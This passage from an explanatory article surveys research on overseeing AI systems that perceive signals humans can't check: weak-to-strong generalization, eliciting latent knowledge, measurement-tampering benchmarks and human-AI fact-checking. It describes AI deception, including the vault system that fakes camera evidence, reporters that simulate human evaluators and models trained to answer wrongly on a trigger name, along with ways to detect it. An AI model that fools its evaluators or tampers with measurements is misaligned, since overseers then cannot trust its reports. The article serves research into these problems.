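[(1 − ρ₋ᵧ) ℓ(t, y) − ρᵧ ℓ(t, −y)] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋),

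where −y is the opposite label. Averaged over the random label errors, this equals the loss that the true labels would have given.

Suppose labelers miss 40% of diseased scans and raise no false alarms, and the ordinary loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The corrected loss is the same as the ordinary loss for scans labeled healthy. For a scan labeled diseased, the corrected loss is 1/0.6, or about 1.67, for predicting "healthy" and −0.4/0.6, or about −0.67, for predicting "diseased". Take ten diseased scans, six of them correctly labeled. The total corrected loss is 4 × 1 − 6 × 0.67 ≈ 0 for predicting "diseased" on all ten and 6 × 1.67 ≈ 10 for predicting "healthy" on all ten. The ordinary loss would give the same totals if all ten labels were correct.

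On an artificial dataset, the corrected methods were more than 88% accurate even with 40% of the labels corrupted. But Natarajan and colleagues assume that the chance of an error depends only on the true class. In the example with 40 hidden scans, labelers who make no random errors would also miss 40% of the diseased cases, but always the same 40. Each hidden scan is labeled "healthy", so predicting "diseased" for it gives a loss of 1 and predicting "healthy" gives a loss of 0, with or without the correction. A network that can tell hidden scans from visible ones will still learn to label the hidden ones "healthy".

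### A small model in place of the human

In 2023, researchers at OpenAI looked for a way to study people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small language model as a stand-in for the person:

1. They trained a small model on correct labels for a task. This was the supervisor.
2. The supervisor labeled new examples, with mistakes.
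3. They trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels.
4. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels, as a ceiling.

Their measure was the *performance gap recovered*:

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor is 60% accurate, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap. A student that only matches its supervisor scores 0.

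The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, which newer models have long since surpassed. Pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest. The tasks were chess puzzles, 22 sets of language questions, and *reward modeling*, which here meant predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer.

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | Best improvement |
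|---|---|---|
| Language questions | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding confidence raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap in size |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, up to about 40% with supervisors closer to the student's size | Passing the labels through models of intermediate size |
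| Reward modeling | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Further training on the task's text without labels |

An extra term in the loss rewarded confidence by reinforcing the student's own predictions, even where they contradicted the labels. None of the improvements worked on every task. Reward modeling, the task closest to how companies use human feedback, had the worst results.

Students also copied some of their supervisors' errors. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. Stopping training at peak accuracy would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the performance gap on language questions and about 5 in reward modeling, but finding the peak required the correct labels. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, which surprised the researchers because larger models have more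 capacity to copy.

### Which errors a student inherits

The radio network that beat its camera teacher could not reproduce the camera's mistakes about posters, because a poster leaves no trace in the echoes. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, turn this idea into a formula for students that learn in a simple, linear way, such as a new last layer on top of a frozen network. They split a supervisor's error into a part that the student can represent and a part that it can't. In the basic case, measured by average squared error,

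student's error = A + the part it can represent,

where A is the error the student would have even with perfect labels. The student beats its supervisor only if the part it filters out is larger than A. In one example, the supervisors' average error is 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending on which part of the supervisors' error it can represent.

An extra sensor doesn't automatically protect a student model from a labeler's blind spot, and it may make the blind spot easier to learn. Suppose all 100 diseased scans have a texture that no healthy scan has, but labelers mark only the 60 that also contain a visible mass as diseased. A network given only texture measurements can't tell those 60 from the other 40. Since 60% of the scans with that texture are labeled diseased, it learns to flag all 100. A network given the whole scan can use the visible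 mass to separate the two groups, and with enough training it learns to label the other 40 healthy.

The student's pretraining also matters. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) analyzes a simplified network that learned a hard skill in pretraining. Its teacher can't learn that skill but has learned an easier, more specialized one. The student can learn the easier skill from the teacher's imperfect labels without losing the hard one, though too much training on those labels can make it forget the hard skill. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) study a different simplified network and likewise find that, with plenty of data, the student corrects wrong labels early in training but can then get worse if overtrained.

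A network pretrained on unlabeled scans might group tumors that labelers cannot see with the visible ones, learn from the labels that this group is tumors, and flag both kinds. Further training on the same labels could teach it to miss the tumors that labelers miss, and without outside evidence the developers would not know when to stop training.

Other studies find that a student can improve on its teacher without knowing anything extra. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) finds that a limited number of teacher-labeled examples can be enough, even if both models have the same capacity. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, describe a setting in which the student's error shrinks with the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error to a tenth cuts the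 student's to a hundredth. They also identify conditions under which the student doesn't improve.

Whether a student can improve on its teacher also depends on the kind of error the teacher makes. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) splits a teacher's error into variance, which would change if the teacher had trained on a different sample, and bias, which would remain. When variance dominates, some student can always improve on the teacher's rate of learning, but reducing bias requires further conditions. A blind spot shared by all labelers is closer to bias.

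### Whether small models make human mistakes

Small models and human labelers may make different errors as supervisors, because a small model fails at a task for lack of ability, whereas a person labeling a scan may lack the evidence. Results from one may therefore not apply to the other.

Burns and colleagues raise two versions of this objection themselves. First, large models may lack the features needed to predict a small model's mistakes, but future systems will probably be good at predicting what a person would say, so they may copy human errors more easily. Second, the student models had already been pretrained on huge amounts of human writing, including many examples of people doing such tasks well, so the labels could draw out knowledge the models already had.

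Both points matter more for sensor data. A rule such as "call the scan healthy unless a mass is visible" is simple enough for a network to learn easily. There is also no large body of writing that correctly interprets textures people can't see, so the student may have no such knowledge for the labels to draw out.

In reply, Burns and colleagues tested artificial supervisors with different kinds of errors. Students did better when the errors were harder to imitate, and rewarding confidence could help even when the errors were easy to imitate. This suggests that the effect doesn't depend entirely on the quirks of small models. But it also supports the objection, because a blind spot produces errors that are easy to imitate. If the student starts out with the wrong answer, rewarding confidence would only make it more certain that a hidden tumor is healthy tissue.

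Burns and colleagues suggest also trying the experiment with labels from third-grade children in place of a small model's. For a test closer to the case of medical sensors, researchers could train one network on radiologists' labels and another on later diagnoses, then score both against diagnoses of new patients. The share of the gap recovered would show how well a network can learn to detect what its labelers miss on that kind of scan.

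### Many cheap labels and a few good ones

A hospital may be able to afford biopsies or long follow-up for only some patients. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied how to divide a budget between cheap, unreliable labels and expensive, correct ones. A small language model supplied the cheap labels, which cost a tenth as much as the correct ones. The researchers trained a larger model with 8 billion parameters on the cheap labels first, then on the correct ones. The table shows the best mix at each budget, averaged over three language tasks.

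| Budget, in correct labels | Accuracy | Share of labels that were cheap |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 60% | 100% |
| 65 | 70% | 100% |
| 257 | 77% | 90% |
| 1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| 4,097 | 87% | 0% |

With a very small budget, buying only cheap labels worked best, because the money could buy only a few dozen correct labels, which were too few to train on. With a large budget, cheap labels were a waste. A mix worked best in between. At a budget of 257, nine in ten labels were cheap, but they took up only about half the money.

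More capable models needed fewer correct labels. On another set of questions, 1,024 correct labels did not reliably bring out what the 8-billion-parameter model knew, while 256 brought out most of what a 70-billion-parameter model knew.

These thresholds probably don't carry over to labelers with a shared blind spot. The small model's labels were right often enough to improve the student, but only correct labels can teach a network to find tumors that the cheap labels always miss. In the example with 1,000 scans, a random sample of 100 would contain about four of the 40 hidden cases. Biopsies of those 100 patients would almost certainly reveal the problem, but four examples are very few to train on.

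Mallen and Belrose also tried buying correct labels for the examples the student was least certain about after training on cheap labels. At a budget of 257, this raised accuracy from 77% to 79%. With a shared blind spot, this method could fail badly, because the student may be certain that cases with hidden tumors are healthy and never select them. Some of the correct labels should therefore go to cases picked at random.

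Correct labels can also help developers decide how much to trust each supervisor. Li and Cai construct two situations in which each of two supervisors gives the same answers, so unlabeled data cannot distinguish one situation from the other. In the first, training the best student requires weights of 5/8 for the first supervisor and 3/8 for the second, and in the other, the weights are reversed. A modest number of correct labels can show which weights to use, and the number needed depends on how many supervisors there are, not on how complex the student is.

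### Specialists who rule answers out

Sometimes no single person can give the right answer, but several people can each exclude a wrong one. A cardiologist may not know what a patient has but be sure it isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses such judgments to measure the accuracy of an AI system.

Each question has K possible answers, and each answer has its own specialist. For every question, the software picks one specialist at random and asks only whether the answer is theirs. A yes provides an ordinary label, and a no rules out one answer. Let q be the share of questions, among those with a no, on which the AI system avoids the excluded answer. A correct system always avoids it, while a wrong one picks it with probability 1/(K − 1). The system's accuracy is therefore

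(K − 1)q − (K − 2).

With four possible answers and 100 exclusions, a system that picks the excluded answer 10 times has q = 0.9 and an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%.

An exclusion carries less information than a full answer. With K possible answers, the method needs n × (1 + (K − 2)/accuracy) exclusions to match the precision of *n* ordinary labels. That is about 3.9 times as many in this example, but 71 times as many with 16 possible answers and a system that is right 20% of the time.

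Yin and colleagues tested the estimate in five comparisons on four standard benchmarks. With enough exclusions to match the precision of ordinary labels, the estimate was within about 2 to 4 percentage points of the accuracy measured on the full answer key. When they combined exclusions with ordinary labels, it was within 1 point in four of the five comparisons, but almost 6 points too high on the smallest benchmark.

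They also used the estimate to guide software that automatically redesigns a team of AI agents. On three benchmarks, the resulting systems did better than hand-designed ones. For each search method, they tried both the share q and the corrected accuracy as the guide and reported whichever worked better, which may slightly overstate the results.

The researchers generated the exclusions from the answer keys, without real specialists, so every exclusion was correct. The method suits problems where each specialist can reliably recognize their own field, such as a software failure where engineers can each check their own component. But a specialist who can't see the relevant signal will sometimes exclude the right answer.

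Suppose four specialists each fail to recognize 40% of the cases in their own field, and an AI system answers all 1,000 questions correctly. About 250 questions reach the right specialist, who wrongly excludes the correct answer in 100 of them. The other 750 reach the wrong specialist, who correctly says the case is not in their field. Specialists have then excluded an answer in 850 cases, and the system chose the excluded answer in 100 of those, so the formula gives it an accuracy of 65%.

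## Asking a system what its sensors show

When people can't see the signal that an answer depends on, an AI system may still have detected it. Developers could train the system to answer questions about what it has detected. But training requires them to judge its answers, and they can judge only the ones they can check.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gave this problem its name. Latent knowledge here means information that a model's internal calculations contain but its answers may leave out.

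### The guarded vault

Their example is a vault with a diamond inside and a camera pointed at it. An AI system operates the vault's equipment, which is too complicated for people to run. It chooses what to do in three steps:

1. A network called the *predictor* receives the video so far and a possible plan, and predicts what the camera will show if the system follows the plan.
2. Another model, which has learned from people's ratings, scores the predicted video.
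3. The system carries out the plan with the highest score.

A plan that ends with a fake diamond in front of the camera scores as well as one that protects the real diamond. But the predictor could hardly forecast the video correctly without computing that the diamond gets swapped, so its internal numbers should contain this information.

The obvious remedy is a *reporter*, an extra output that uses the predictor's internal numbers to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. Developers would train it on simple cases, where people are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers correctly in complicated ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce:

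- The *direct translator* converts the predictor's information into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the point where the diamond is and names the place.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and the plan, and gives that answer.

People are right about all the training cases, so both reporters answer them correctly and get the same score. They differ only when a plan fools the camera. The translator then reports that the diamond is gone, and the simulator reports that it is safe. If people instead made predictable mistakes in the training cases, the simulator would score better than the translator, because it would reproduce those mistakes. A network that learns to call a scan healthy whenever radiologists would see nothing on it has become a human simulator.

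### Two fixes and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject a proposal as soon as they can describe a plausible system for which it fails, even if that system is unlikely.

One proposal is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people who are watching, and then label the result. Suppose people could think of a hundred ways to deceive the camera. The operator uses one, and an observer who checks for three others concludes that nothing happened. A reporter that simulates this observer now gives wrong answers in training, while the direct translator gives correct ones.

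The counterexample is a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer, who checks for all hundred. This reporter answers every training question correctly but still misses a deception that relies on physics no human knows. Developers could use AI assistants to teach people more physics so they could label more cases. But discovering patterns by training a network may take far fewer resources than any process that also makes people understand them, so the predictor could still know physics that people don't.

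Another proposal is to penalize complicated reporters. The human simulator needs a whole model of how people reason, whereas the translator only needs to match human concepts to parts of the predictor. The penalty favors the translator as long as the matching is simple. Suppose simulating a person takes 50 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Translation might take 5 million for a predictor that represents solid objects, and 500 million for one that represents only atoms. The penalty would select the translator in the first case and the simulator in the second.

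Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about penalizing computing time, because the translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed, while the simulator has to simulate a person's reasoning from scratch. The penalty helps only if the training questions include some that a simulated person would need a lot of reasoning to answer.

### Several sensors that can all read well

Owners of a real vault would install several sensors. A deceptive plan would then have to fool all of them, and a failed attempt might leave contradictory readings. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four text datasets for testing whether such contradictions help detect tampering.

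Each example has a hidden true answer and several yes-or-no measurements of it. In the *trusted* examples, every measurement is correct. In the *untrusted* ones, all the measurements are sometimes positive even though the true answer is no, which Roger and colleagues call a fake positive. A detection method receives the texts and measurements but not the true answers. Its score is the AUC for telling real positives from fake ones.

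All the methods start with a language model that has learned to predict the measurements. In one method, researchers then train a probe on the model's activations to separate trusted examples from untrusted ones whose measurements disagree. They apply this probe to examples whose measurements are all positive, hoping that successful tampering resembles failed tampering inside the model.

A second method trains a probe to separate trusted positives from untrusted positives, on the theory that fake positives look stranger than real ones. A third removes from the internal numbers the information about whether all measurements are positive, then trains a probe on the trusted examples. A fourth retrains the model itself but leaves out part of the untrusted data. The baselines are a model trained only on trusted examples and the measurement predictor itself.

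| Examples | Hidden question | Measurements | AUC for predicting one measurement | Detection of fake positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short programs about a vault | Is the diamond still there? | Three properties of the vault's contents | 0.97 | All four methods beat the baselines |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | Did it make the money? | Three checks by an auditor | 0.92 | Probe for disagreement did best, far from perfect |
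| Instructions for rewriting a text | Does the text meet a certain condition? | Three properties of the rewritten text | 0.84 | Probe for disagreement beat the baselines, well below the ceiling |
| Computer programs with tests | Is the program correct? | Results of the tests | 0.77 | No method beat the baselines |

The ceiling is the score of a probe trained on the true answers. Roger and colleagues say in one place that the methods nearly reach this ceiling on the vault programs, and in another that the methods do not come close to it.

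In the collections in the last two rows, no failed attempt leaves strong evidence of tampering, which may explain the poorer results. The models also predicted the measurements less well on these collections, so they may not have represented the hidden answer at all.

A method that relies on failed attempts may stop working as systems improve, even if it works now. Suppose an attempt has an independent 80% chance of fooling each of three sensors. It fools all three 51% of the time and leaves contradictory readings 48% of the time, so the probe has plenty of examples to learn from. If the chance rises to 99% per sensor, only 3% of attempts leave contradictory readings. The benchmark doesn't test this, because its examples are fixed and no system is learning to avoid detection.

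### Models trained to give wrong answers

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) created models whose answers can contradict their internal information. They trained each model to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the question and to make a particular mistake when the name was Bob. In addition problems, for example, the model had to accept a sum for Bob if its first digit was one too high, such as 12 + 25 = 47. They used 12 sets of questions and eight base models, the largest with 12 billion parameters.

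They then trained probes on Alice's questions and tested them on Bob's. As with the vault's reporter, the training doesn't determine what a probe learns. The correct answer to Alice's questions is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe could learn to detect either one.

Probes on the middle layers of the networks mostly indicated the correct answer for Bob, even though the model's output was wrong. Probes on later layers sometimes matched the wrong output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer whose probe did nearly as well as the best one on Alice's questions. A developer can apply this rule without knowing any of Bob's correct answers, though the researchers proposed it after seeing that middle layers gave better results.

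In the hardest test, probes were trained only on Alice's easiest questions and applied to Bob's hardest. The best method reached an average AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.53 for a probe trained on Bob's wrong labels and 0.87 for one trained on the correct labels for Alice's questions. It therefore recovered about 75% of the gap between those two probes, or 89% when the test did not also go from easy to hard questions. Recovery varied widely and was only 40% on science exam questions.

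The researchers also built a detector that learned what the probes' outputs normally look like on Alice's easy questions and flagged unusual patterns. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUC of 0.95. It was less accurate on sets where the model's answers for Bob and Alice hardly differed, which suggests that it was not reacting to the name alone.

These results show that a probe can recover the right answer from a model's internal numbers even when the model gives a wrong one. But Mallen and colleagues had trained every model on correct answers to the same kind of question, so the models held the information in a form the probe could detect. A network trained on radar echoes may have no internal feature that corresponds to a human concept such as "a person behind the wall".

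Later work has tried other ways to recover hidden information. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The word appeared in neither its training data nor its instructions. The researchers found the word by questioning the model and also by analyzing its internal numbers. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside a model, with access to the model's internal states, and contrasts this with earlier work that trained separate decoders to interpret them. If developers train a persona or decoder on cases with known answers, they face the same uncertainty as with the vault's reporter.

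Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, instead tell the model how good its evaluator is. In one experiment, a language model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. When the user was wrong, the model earned 1 point for rejecting the answer and *s* points for accepting it, with *s* ranging from 0.5 to 1.5. Each question came with a description of how easily the evaluator was swayed. After training, the researchers described an evaluator who could not be swayed at all, a case the model had never encountered. The model then accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions.

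The result was unstable because three of the nine training runs failed to produce the effect. The model had also received some truthful feedback, since rejecting a wrong answer earned more whenever *s* was below 1. To apply the method to hidden tumors, developers would probably also need evaluators who can recognize at least some of the tumors.

### Turning a signal into something a person can check

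People don't have to take a system's answer on trust if the system, or a second one, can translate the signal into evidence they understand. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drone that sends its camera and lidar data to an operator. The operator receives all the lidar points but can't interpret them, so the drone may estimate the shape and distance of nearby objects much better than the operator can.

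Software could draw the lidar points as solid surfaces. The operator would understand this picture but couldn't tell from it whether a surface was in the right place. The researchers who generated skeletons from radio echoes needed eight extra cameras to check them. If developers also trained the software on operators' approval, it could learn to produce convincing scenes instead of accurate ones.

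The system could also point to evidence, for example by marking the part of the camera image where it has detected a cable. This works if the operator can see the cable once they know where to look. It doesn't help a radiologist when the marked tissue looks normal.

People can test some of a system's predictions without understanding the signal behind them. If the system reports a cable at head height behind a tree, a person can walk there and look. Such tests take time, though, and some predictions are dangerous to test or can be confirmed only after the harm has occurred.

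### Fact-checkers with an AI assistant

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, measured how different kinds of assistance affect people's judgments of whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. The study treated the majority verdict of three trained fact-checkers as correct, so it can't reveal mistakes they shared.

An AI model searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and used agreement among the valid runs as its confidence. The model was right 87.7% of the time. Online workers without help were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote.

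The people were still useful where the AI was unsure. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Using the human verdicts for those sentences got about 30 more of them right and raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. This is *complementarity*, meaning that people and AI together do better than either alone.

Ten separate groups then judged uncertain sentences with different amounts of help. The table shows the average accuracy of individual workers on the 280 sentences.

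| What the workers saw | AI verdict correct | AI verdict wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is calculated from the other two figures in its row and the AI's accuracy of 60.5%. Workers who saw the full output did best when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they did much worse than people with no help, even though the screen warned them that the AI could be mistaken. Paying a bonus for accuracy did not remove the effect. Showing workers two AI arguments for opposite verdicts avoided this over-reliance but didn't improve their accuracy either.

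Search results and quotations helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. With this assistance, a new round of majority votes on the uncertain sentences raised the combined accuracy to 91.3%. Some of this gain may have come from practice, because people from all the earlier rounds could take part. In a later round, workers without help scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%. The quotations no longer made a significant difference, and seeing the AI's full output, including its verdicts and confidence, made workers less accurate.

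Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found a smaller benefit in a broader test, described in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, with questions about science, long documents, facts and deception. The AI model, GPT-5-mini, was right on 68.9% of the test questions and the human majority on 49.9%. Choosing between their answers by confidence gave 69.3%. The people were right and the AI wrong in only 8.9% of cases, so a perfect choice would have reached about 78%.

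Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, on questions where it was unsure. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. Most of the gain came from people adopting correct suggestions. When the AI was wrong, human accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant.

People can also rely on an AI too little. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which people gave AI predictions too little weight, but also put in less effort when a prediction was confident. Telling people to trust the AI more, or to trust it less, would therefore not solve both problems.

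The quotations in Jain and colleagues' study worked because people could read them and compare them with the sentence. People can't do this with lidar points or tissue textures until someone translates them, and a person who can't check the translation is in much the same position as the workers who saw only a verdict.

### From checkable cases to the rest

Some researchers expect truthful answers to carry over from cases that people can check to cases they can't. Harris and colleagues summarize one argument for this, which is that networks tend to learn simple functions first, and that reporting the truth may be simpler for a model that already represents it than reproducing an evaluator's mistakes. Supporters can cite OpenAI's experiments in which large models corrected some errors made by the small models that labeled their training data. They can also cite the probes that carried over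 from Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones.

Skeptics reply that this evidence can't show what happens in cases nobody can check. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method based only on feedback about a system's behavior can guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. Feedback can depend only on what the evaluators observe, so a system that always gives the answer they would accept gets the highest possible reward in every situation, including new ones. The reward therefore doesn't favor an honest system over this one. Skeptics can also cite the students that copied their supervisors' systematic errors and the probes on later layers that followed the model's wrong output.

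The proof rules out a guarantee of honest reporting, but honest reporting could still be the usual result. The proof also does not rule out methods that use a system's internal numbers as well as its behavior. The experiments show that truthful information often carries over in language models, which have learned human concepts from human writing. They give less reason to expect this from a network that has learned mainly from echoes or scans.

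Medical records allow a more direct test. Researchers could train a reporter only on scans where radiologists can see whether there is a tumor, then question it about scans that looked normal but came from patients later diagnosed with cancer. A human simulator would call these scans healthy, but an honest reporter would too if its network had not detected the cancer. The researchers would therefore also need a probe trained on later diagnoses to find out whether the network had detected it. If the reporter flagged the cancers, that would be good evidence that its honesty extends beyond what radiologists can see. A skeptic could still object that the later diagnoses made these cases checkable, and that the reporter might fail on a condition that no later test reveals.
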